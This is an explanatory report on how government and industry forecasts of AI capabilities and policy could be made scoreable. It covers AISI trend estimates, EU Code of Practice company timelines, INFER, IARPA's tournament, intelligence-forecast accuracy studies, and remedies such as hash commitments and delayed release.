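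Neither estimate included a probability that the growth would continue to a particular date, so neither was a forecast. Calling the November estimate a failed forecast would therefore be unfair, but AISI also can't claim credit for a forecast when a trend holds.

Without a probability, it would also be hard to say how badly the trends failed, even though readers could measure the size of the error. Suppose the length tripled in six months. That would be embarrassing if AISI had been 95 per cent sure that growth would stay below 2.5 times, but unremarkable if it had given tripling a 30 per cent chance.

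AISI could make its next estimate a scoreable forecast by adding a sentence such as "There is a 70 per cent chance that, by 30 June 2027, at least one model we have tested will complete eight-hour cyber tasks at least 80 per cent of the time." It would also have to keep the same tasks, computing budget for each attempt and method of estimating how long a human expert would need. If AISI made the tasks harder before the deadline, an unchanged model could appear to get worse.

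The rules should also cover models that exceed what the tests can measure. Once a model solves the hardest test available, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with AISI's most advanced cyber test, the results can show only that its limit is above that level. AISI could still resolve a forecast about passing that test, but not one about the exact length of task the model can manage.

The AI Security Institute might already have forecasts like this. It describes part of its job as informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments about emerging capabilities and risks, and those officials presumably ask what will happen next. Any probabilities it gives them privately, however precise, do not meet the requirement that forecasts be public.

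### The EU's plan for company forecasts

In the EU, AI companies have agreed to make forecasts themselves under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments they can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

The chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a company that signs it to write a framework for managing these risks. The company normally defines tiers of increasing danger for each risk. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. For example, if its models have reached the second tier for cyberattacks, it must estimate when one will exceed that tier.

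The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A range such as "between 2027 and 2029" has no probability attached, so if the company passes the tier in 2030, readers can't tell whether it had thought a date that late very unlikely. A distribution that gives "a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2027 and a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028" can be scored on both dates.

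Under the chapter, companies can also forecast general trends in algorithms, computing, data and energy use to understand a risk. Once a model is on the market, they have to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, taking into account how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. Each update needs a date, a version number and a list of changes, so a regulator could check how accurate an old estimate was.

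METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, included the heading "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" in a sample framework based mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). This suggests that the requirement is clear enough for a company to plan for, though it doesn't show how any real company fills in the section.

The public may never see most of these estimates. Companies give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and the office must treat it as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act, according to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies also commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks, but only "as necessary", according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial guide by one of the chapter's vice-chairs. A company could probably leave its timeline out of the summary, and then only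 the AI Office could score it.

Even the AI Office would have difficulty scoring these forecasts. Companies define their own tiers, so a third tier at one company may be less dangerous than a second tier at another. Each company can also influence whether its forecast comes true by delaying a model or training it sooner, so the forecast is partly a business plan. The Code accepts that information about companies' future activities may change.

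A shared forecast would avoid some of these problems. The EU has a taskforce in which the AI Office and the companies that signed the Code discuss how to implement it. At the taskforce's March 2026 meeting, FRI gave a presentation, and the participants considered a proposal for companies to make forecasts twice a year. The individual answers would be anonymised and aggregated. It isn't known whether anyone paid FRI, so this may not have been a commission in the ordinary sense.

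The Code already allows for such an arrangement, because companies can take into account "aggregate forecasts" made with other companies when setting their own timelines. The experts who drafted the safety chapter also thought the AI Office needed help with forecasting. In the statement that accompanies the chapter, they warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier and considering what they meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records. Regular company forecasts would give such a unit information to use, but would hardly replace it.

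No later decision on the proposal has turned up. The taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes talks on how companies monitor models after release, how they respect copyright, and when they may take extra risks because a competitor has released an unsafe system. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) covers the same subjects and dates the AI Office's account to 3 August. Neither article mentions company forecasts. The companies may have rejected the idea or be working on it between meetings.

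If the AI Office published the aggregate along with the question, the date and the resolution rule, outsiders could score it. They couldn't score individual companies, because they wouldn't know which probability came from which company. Suppose four companies estimate the chance that some model will pass a certain biology test by the end of 2027. They answer 10, 20, 30 and 80 per cent, and the AI Office publishes the average, 35 per cent. If a model passes, the aggregate's Brier score is (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225. The company that said 80 per cent scores much better, at 0.04, and the one that said 10 per cent much worse, at 0.81, but the public can't identify either.

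The AI Office could reveal a little more without naming anyone. For a simple average, there is an exact relationship:

average of the individual scores = score of the aggregate + variance of the forecasts

The variance measures how widely the forecasts are spread around their average. In this example it is 0.0725, so the average individual score is 0.4225 + 0.0725 = 0.495. If the AI Office published the variance too, readers could work out how well the companies did on average. Aggregates are useful because the variance can't be negative, so an average forecast never scores worse than its contributors do on average, though it can score much worse than the best of them.

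Anonymity is harder to protect in a small group, and the drafters of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have obligations for systemic risk. If a fifth company joins the four in the example, the others keep their answers and the average rises from 35 to 40 per cent, the newcomer must have said 60 per cent, because (140 + 60) ÷ 5 = 40. Publishing the median instead would protect the newcomer's answer better. It would rise from 25 to 30 per cent, which would reveal only that the newcomer had said 30 per cent or more.

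One good reason to accept these limits is that a company required to publish forecasts under its own name might reveal when it planned to release a model, or choose a number that wouldn't worry regulators and investors. Anonymity makes both less likely. But it also removes the reward for accuracy, since a company can forecast carelessly twice a year without being embarrassed by its record. To address this, the organisation that collects the answers could privately score each company and tell it the result.

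The organiser should also collect every company's answer before showing anyone the others' answers. If companies see the last aggregate before they answer again, some will move their answers towards it, and the next aggregate will contain less independent judgement than it seems to.

### INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

A public website in the United States has been collecting the kind of forecast that the EU taskforce has only discussed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started it in 2020 as Foretell. It later moved to a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the defence and intelligence agencies, and became INFER. The research institute RAND then took it over and now runs it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

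The US government has backed the site but did not necessarily commission every question on it. The organisers can write questions themselves, and other funders may support part of the work. A researcher would need to find out who paid for the questions at the time before counting the site's forecasts as government-sponsored.

Each question has a closing date and an explanation of how the organisers will resolve it. Volunteers and selected forecasters enter probabilities, which they can update as often as they like, and the site displays a combined forecast. Topics have included competition between the United States and China in AI, the supply of advanced chips, and AI legislation. Many questions are about what governments and companies will do rather than what models will be able to do. These are often easier to resolve because organisers can check, for example, whether a law passed by a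 certain date.

This meets all four conditions for scoring. The site also calculates Brier scores, using the version that adds up the errors for every possible answer, as in the example with the four OECD scenarios. On a yes-or-no question, this version counts the same error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no". Scores therefore run from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. Halving the site's scores on these questions makes them comparable with scores from the simpler formula.

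The site also uses relative scores, which compare a forecaster with others who answered the same question. These are useful because some questions are much easier than others. Someone who forecasts only that Congress won't pass a major AI law next week will get an excellent Brier score, but nearly everyone else will too, so the relative score will show little skill.

Forecasts that change over time are also hard to score, because the result depends on which days are counted. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and the combined forecast stays at 30 per cent for 80 days, jumps to 95 per cent when the news leaks, and stays there until the event happens on the last day. On the simpler scale, the final forecast scores 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. The average over all 100 days is 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.0025, or about 0.39, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent. The average would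 matter much more to a minister who needed the warning two months earlier.

Anyone judging the site's record on AI should therefore choose the method before looking at the results. One reasonable method is to take the combined forecast on each resolved AI question 30 days before the outcome was known, and compare it with a simple rule such as "nothing will change". The evaluation should at least count the questions that the organisers cancelled for unclear wording, since a site that cancels many difficult questions can seem more accurate than it is.

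### IARPA's forecasting tournament

Much of this work is modelled on Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. ACE mainly tested whether better ways of collecting and combining people's judgements could produce more accurate forecasts. Its questions were mostly about world politics and economics, such as elections, conflicts and exchange rates, so it is a precedent for AI forecasting rather than an example of it.

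The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA paid five research teams to recruit their own forecasters and asked all of them the same questions, about 500 over the four years. Every day, each team had to submit a probability for each open question. IARPA scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known and compared them with the simple average of a control group's forecasts. It wanted a team to beat this average by 20 per cent in the first year and 50 per cent in the fourth.

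This arrangement solved several problems of ordinary forecasting contracts. The sponsor fixed the questions and rules before anyone answered, so no team could later claim to have meant something else. The daily deadline prevented teams from waiting until an outcome was obvious. Because several teams answered the same questions, IARPA could tell a skilled team from one with easy questions, which DSIT can't do when it hires a single group.

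The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting competition. Tetlock says it beat the control group by about 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. IARPA then stopped funding the other teams' entries.

The project also ran randomized experiments on its forecasters. Some received about an hour's training in probability, some worked in teams, and others worked alone. Tetlock reports that the training improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent and that teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals in the first year. The best forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, mostly remained very good in later years, so their early success wasn't just luck. To combine the forecasts, the project gave more weight to people with better records and then moved the average closer to 0 or 100 per cent. This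 last step helps when people hold different pieces of evidence, because each is more cautious than someone with all of it would be.

Outsiders can check much of this because the project put its questions and individual forecasts in Harvard University's public data archive. Researchers can rescore the forecasts, test other ways of combining them and look for mistakes in the original analysis. They can't do this for the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret information, because the analysts' individual forecasts aren't in the public data.

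The tournament's success may not carry over fully to AI. Most of its questions closed within a year, while the safety report's scenarios are for 2030. Forecasters also have only a few years of experience with AI models that can do hours of work, compared with hundreds of past elections to learn from. A sponsor could still copy the design almost unchanged for short-term AI questions, asking three or four suppliers for daily probabilities on 100 questions about test results, chip sales and new laws. Within a year, it would know which supplier to ask about 2030.

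### Results for the five cases

In the table, "partly" means that a forecast meets only part of a condition, or that readers would have to look up the details in the original study. The EU aggregate is a proposal, so its row describes what would happen if the AI Office published it with full rules.

| Case | Public | Dated | Probability or quantity | Resolution criteria | Can outsiders score it? |
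|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report: range for progress to 2030 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safety report: FRI's FrontierMath forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, with FRI's full rules, but as quantities |
| Safety report: pilot study on faster progress | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Only if the full study gives a date and a measure |
| AISI: doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months | Yes | No target date | A past rate | No | No, unless someone turns them into forecasts |
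| EU: each company's timeline to a higher risk tier | Mostly not | Yes | Range or probabilities | The company's own tiers | No, though the AI Office might |
| EU: proposed aggregate of company forecasts | If published | If published | If published | If published | The aggregate yes, individual companies no |
| INFER, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IARPA's tournament (not about AI) | Yes, for the winning team's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

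## How withheld forecasts distort a track record, and ways to score them later

A sponsor can make a supplier look much more accurate than it is by publishing only some of its forecasts, even if every published forecast is genuine and meets the conditions for scoring.

### What selective release does to a score

Suppose a supplier gives each of ten events a probability of 0.8, and eight of them happen. Each forecast's Brier score is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The average for the full set is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. If the sponsor withholds the two misses, the published average is 0.04.

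Withholding the misses helps a bad supplier even more. The second supplier in the table also gives a probability of 0.8 ten times, but only five of its events happen.

| What the sponsor publishes | First supplier's score | Second supplier's score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten forecasts | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Only the forecasts of events that happened | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Five forecasts chosen at random | 0.16 on average | 0.34 on average |

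The second supplier's score across all its forecasts is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 0.5 every time. Once the sponsor has removed the misses, readers can't tell the two suppliers apart.

Withholding forecasts at random makes the average score less reliable but doesn't bias it. Suppose the first supplier's events are independent and each has a true probability of 0.8. A single forecast scores 0.04 with probability 0.8 and 0.64 with probability 0.2, so the standard deviation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.24. The standard error, which measures how far an average score typically falls from its long-run value, is about 0.08 for ten forecasts (0.24 ÷ √10) and about 0.11 for five (0.24 ÷ √5).

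Sponsors usually withhold forecasts for security, commercial or political reasons, and rarely at random. This can bias the public record even when the sponsor doesn't know any outcomes. If the most sensitive questions are also the hardest, a sponsor that withholds those forecasts for good security reasons will leave the public with the supplier's easiest work.

Readers can partly allow for missing forecasts if they know how many there are. Suppose a reader sees the first supplier's eight successes and knows that the sponsor withheld two other forecasts. Each missing forecast must score between 0 and 1, so the average over all ten must be between 0.32 ÷ 10 = 0.032 and 2.32 ÷ 10 = 0.232. Even at worst, the supplier did better than someone who always says 0.5, who would score 0.25. But if the supplier made 40 forecasts and the sponsor withheld 32, the average could be as high as 32.32 ÷ 40,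 or about 0.81. A reader who doesn't know the total can't rule out a score that high.

### Warnings that prevent the event

Even if every forecast is published, a sponsor may act on one and so change the outcome. Suppose forecasters tell a health ministry that there is an 80 per cent chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital network within a year. The ministry replaces its oldest software, and the chance falls to 10 per cent. The forecast's expected Brier score is now 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58, which is very poor, even though the forecast may have been extremely useful to the ministry.

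The forecasters could protect themselves by making two conditional forecasts: an 80 per cent chance of an attack if the ministry keeps the old software, and a 10 per cent chance if it replaces the software by June. Readers could score only the second, because the ministry did replace it. Nobody could tell whether the forecasters had prevented an attack or raised a false alarm, since a year without an attack is consistent with both.

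A sponsor can judge its forecasters' skill mainly on questions whose outcomes it can't influence, such as how a foreign company's next model will do on a public test. This is better than comparing the warnings it acted on with the ones it ignored. Even with many warnings, that comparison would be unfair, because officials probably act on the warnings they find most convincing.

### Release after a fixed delay

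The simplest remedy is to publish the whole forecast after a delay. The contract would set a release date for each forecast, perhaps six months after its deadline, and the supplier would deposit the text with an outside body such as a national archive. That body would publish it on the release date unless the sponsor had given a written reason for further delay.

Publishing the forecasts after a delay would let outsiders see the question, the probability and the reasoning, and score the forecasts themselves. A delay also works well for information that is sensitive only for a time, such as a company's plan to release a model next spring.

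The main weakness is that the sponsor can keep extending the delay, and will be most tempted to do so when the forecast was embarrassing. Long-range forecasts are also difficult, because a 2024 forecast about 2035 wouldn't appear until 2036, when few people may remember that it exists. DSIT, which commissioned the 2024 forecasts from Rethink Priorities, already no longer exists.

Encryption could remove the sponsor's control over when a forecast is released. A contributor to the online discussion *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions* suggests a scheme in which several parties together unlock a text at a set time, but warns that they could collude or take bribes. Governments would probably have a more basic objection, that they couldn't stop the release if the forecast had become dangerous to publish.

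### A public register of questions

A sponsor could publish the questions as soon as it commissions the forecasts, and keep the forecasts private. It would give each question a number, a deadline and a resolution rule, and later record whether the event happened.

The register wouldn't let anyone score the supplier, but it would give the missing total. It would also let other forecasters answer the same questions in public. If they found the questions easy, a good official score would be less impressive. Britain's publication protocol for government social research already calls for departments to publish analysis plans in advance, so the register would be a fairly small change for work the protocol covers.

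Questions can also reveal secrets. An attacker who read "Will an AI system disable the control software at this power station by 2028?" would learn where the government thinks it is weak. For such questions, the register could show only a number and a date, so outsiders could still count the questions but couldn't forecast the answers themselves. A sponsor could also cheat by leaving a question out of the register, and only the supplier or a leaker could reveal that.

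### A hash now and the text later

A cryptographic hash lets a forecaster prove later what she predicted without revealing it now. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same string, or to recover the text from the string except by guessing texts and trying them.

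The procedure has three steps:

1. The supplier writes down the question, probability, deadline and resolution rule, and adds a long random string.
2. It puts the whole text through a standard function such as SHA-256 and publishes the resulting hash in a dated public register.
3. After the deadline, the supplier or sponsor publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can put them through the same function and check that the hash matches.

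Without the random string, a short forecast would be easy to guess. If the question is public, only the probability is secret, and there are 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100. A reader could hash all 101 versions of the forecast in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. A random string of 128 bits multiplies the possibilities by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every string would take about ten billion billion years. The supplier needs a new random string for each forecast, because readers could use a revealed string to guess any other forecast that shared it.

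Software for this already exists. The service described in *Sealed predictions* adds a random value to each prediction before hashing it. But it also stores an encrypted copy of the prediction, which a government could hardly allow for a secret forecast. A department would do better to run the hash function on its own computer and publish only the hash.

A hash proves that a text existed, but it doesn't show whether the supplier wrote others. A supplier could hash eleven forecasts for the same event, at 0 per cent, 10 per cent and so on up to 100, then reveal only the one that turned out best and get a perfect score every time. To prevent this, the supplier must register every forecast, with one numbered entry for each question, and commit to revealing them all. It should register any revision as an update, under a rule set in advance for which version will be scored.

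Publishing a hash does not oblige anyone to reveal the text later. Scorers could give an unrevealed forecast the worst possible score of 1, which would remove the reward for hiding a miss. That would be harsh on a supplier that had lost the random string or whose sponsor had a real security reason for secrecy. Still, even a small contract could include a hash, because it costs almost nothing and reveals almost nothing before the forecast resolves.

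### Scoring by a cleared independent body

If a forecast has to stay secret permanently, people with security clearance can score it privately and publish the results. They should receive each forecast when the supplier makes it, so that nobody can lose or edit the bad ones. After the deadlines, they would determine what happened and report how many forecasts they scored, how accurate those were, and how many they couldn't resolve.

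In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made for senior officials between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10, but these numbers appeared only in internal versions of their reports. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts that both of them judged.

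The forecasts were very accurate, with a Brier score of 0.074. For 94 per cent of them, the event happened when the analyst had put it above 50 per cent and didn't when she had put it at 50 per cent or below. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

Brier score = base-rate score − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The base-rate score is what a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Discrimination measures how well the analysts separated the events that happened from those that didn't, and it accounts for most of their success. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. It was small and came mostly from underconfidence, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

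Because the bias was consistent, Mandel and Barnes could correct for it. Their adjustment, which changed a forecast of 75 per cent to 90 per cent, for instance, cut the typical gap between forecast probability and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying it. The same adjustment would worsen forecasts from analysts who were already overconfident.

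Mandel and Barnes also tested how much the missing cases affected the score. About a fifth of the 1,943 forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. When they included these, with partial marks for the outcome, the score rose to 0.090. When they instead added forecasts that used words such as "might", treating each as 50 per cent, it rose to 0.097. Both scores are still very good, so the exclusions don't explain the result.

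A more serious reservation is that the analysts wrote their own statements instead of answering set questions, so they could have avoided events they found hard to predict. They made few forecasts between 40 and 60 per cent. Canada's defence research agency helped to fund the scoring, so it wasn't fully independent of government. Most of the events were in countries where Canada had little influence, so the forecasts can rarely have prevented what they predicted. A sponsor of AI forecasts that regulates the companies involved couldn't assume its forecasts had so little effect on events.

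Other Canadian studies reached similar results. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, an official report by Mandel, Barnes and Richards, used 1,422 forecasts. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be coded. The analysts had expressed these in words such as "likely", which the researchers converted into numbers. The forecasts were again well calibrated but underconfident.

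Readers of the reports may not have fully benefited from this accuracy. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that accuracy falls substantially when readers interpret the verbal terms for themselves. An analyst may mean 75 per cent by "likely" while a minister takes it to mean 55. Mandel and Irwin therefore recommend putting numbers in the reports. They also point out that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so the Canadian results don't show how accurate other agencies are.

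Other governments' forecasts may be worse than Canada's. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), and found them "overwhelmingly overconfident". Statements they judged 90 per cent likely to be true were true only about 60 per cent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). On those figures, a 90 per cent judgement has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, worse than a guess of 50 per cent. But these officials were answering a survey, while managers and often colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts before anyone scored them. That review, and having to defend a forecast in person, may account for much of the difference. Friedman also found that two minutes of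 training significantly improved the officials' answers, so overconfidence may take little time to reduce.

### Scores from America's classified prediction market

The US intelligence agencies scored their staff's forecasts continuously. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on whether events would happen, and the price of each contract served as their combined estimate of the probability. The market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

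Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared this market with the agencies' written reports. They turned 99 forecasts from 41 reports into questions for the market. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words rather than numbers, the researchers asked five experienced analysts to read them and estimate the probability each report implied. For most questions only two or three of the five did so, because few people had access to the reports and those who did were busy.

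The market's probabilities had a mean absolute error of 0.302, and the reports' implied probabilities had one of 0.416. These errors aren't squared, so readers can't compare them directly with the Canadian Brier score. The market had newer information than the reports, but its lead in accuracy was smaller where the delay was longer, so newer information probably doesn't explain all of it. Neither source was well calibrated. Of the 15 events that the market gave a 60 to 80 per cent chance, only four happened.

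*Too soon to tell*, a published reply, questions whether the market really beat the reports. It points out that the five readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and that their estimates of what the reports implied were strongly correlated with their own views. The readers may therefore have scored their own interpretations more than the reports. Stastny and Lehner's data give this worry some support. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one analyst answered, their readings of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. A cleared scorer can't do much with a forecast that vague, so the sponsor has to ask for numbers at the start.

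The study shows that scorers can often resolve secret forecasts with public evidence. The market's administrators normally decided outcomes from outlets such as the BBC and Reuters, and dropped only two of the study's questions because they couldn't be resolved. A sponsor of AI forecasts could do the same with published test results and company announcements.

The market scored well but wasn't influential. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it by the time its funding ran out in 2020. Samotin and her co-authors interviewed 25 national security professionals about the market and ACE, the forecasting tournament that ran alongside it. Sixty per cent blamed bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent a lack of interest in probabilities, and 48 per cent poor awareness of how accurate the forecasts were. Publishing the scores might have improved that awareness,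 but would probably have done little about the other two problems.

### Publishing only the aggregate score

The remedy that discloses the least is for the sponsor to publish one average score for all its forecasts, perhaps once a year. The public would see no probabilities, unlike under the EU taskforce's proposal, which would combine companies' probabilities.

An average score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the events happened. Suppose a sponsor asks only about disasters, and 5 per cent of them occur. A forecaster who says 5 per cent every time will score 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which beats the Canadian analysts' 0.074 without any ability to tell which disasters are more likely. The sponsor should publish this base-rate score beside the average, along with the number of forecasts scored and the number left out. A short calibration table would also help. It might show, for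 example, that 31 of the 40 events given an 80 per cent chance happened.

Average scores can also reveal a withheld forecast if the sponsor updates them too often. Suppose ten forecasts have an average score of 0.16, and the average rises to 0.204 after one more question closes. The new forecast must have scored 11 × 0.204 − 10 × 0.16, or about 0.64. A reader who knows which question closed, and that the event didn't happen, can work out that the supplier had forecast 80 per cent. Publishing scores in large yearly batches avoids most of this risk.

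The greater weakness is that outsiders have to trust the sponsor's arithmetic and its choice of which forecasts to count. They could at least check the method if the sponsor published it. *Learning from forecast errors*, a Bank of England paper, describes how the Bank evaluates its economic forecasts, and the techniques are available as a software package. An AI sponsor could likewise release its scoring code while keeping the forecasts secret.

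### Whether AI sponsors use these remedies

No AI sponsor described here is known to apply any of the five remedies to forecasts it commissioned. That is weak evidence that none do, because nobody has searched specifically for such arrangements, and a sponsor could score its suppliers privately.

The closest British example is Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site that the government created in 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. By April 2021, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). The site ranks forecasters by accuracy, so the government keeps scores, but it does not appear to have published an overall figure. Forecasters are allowed to use only public information, so there is less reason to keep an aggregate score secret.

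Some of Cosmic Bazaar's questions may well have been about AI. INFER (2023), the American site that RAND now runs, announced that the two platforms would compare forecasts on the same questions about critical science and technology. If the two governments published the questions and both sets of scores, outsiders could see how accurate a closed group of officials had been compared with a public group of forecasters.

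In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) sought a supplier of crowd-forecasting software that could combine numerical probabilities on high-priority questions. One search found no award notice, so it isn't clear whether the department bought any. If it has the software, it could use its new responsibility for AISI to put the institute's questions to government forecasters and keep their scores, without setting up a new body or signing another contract.
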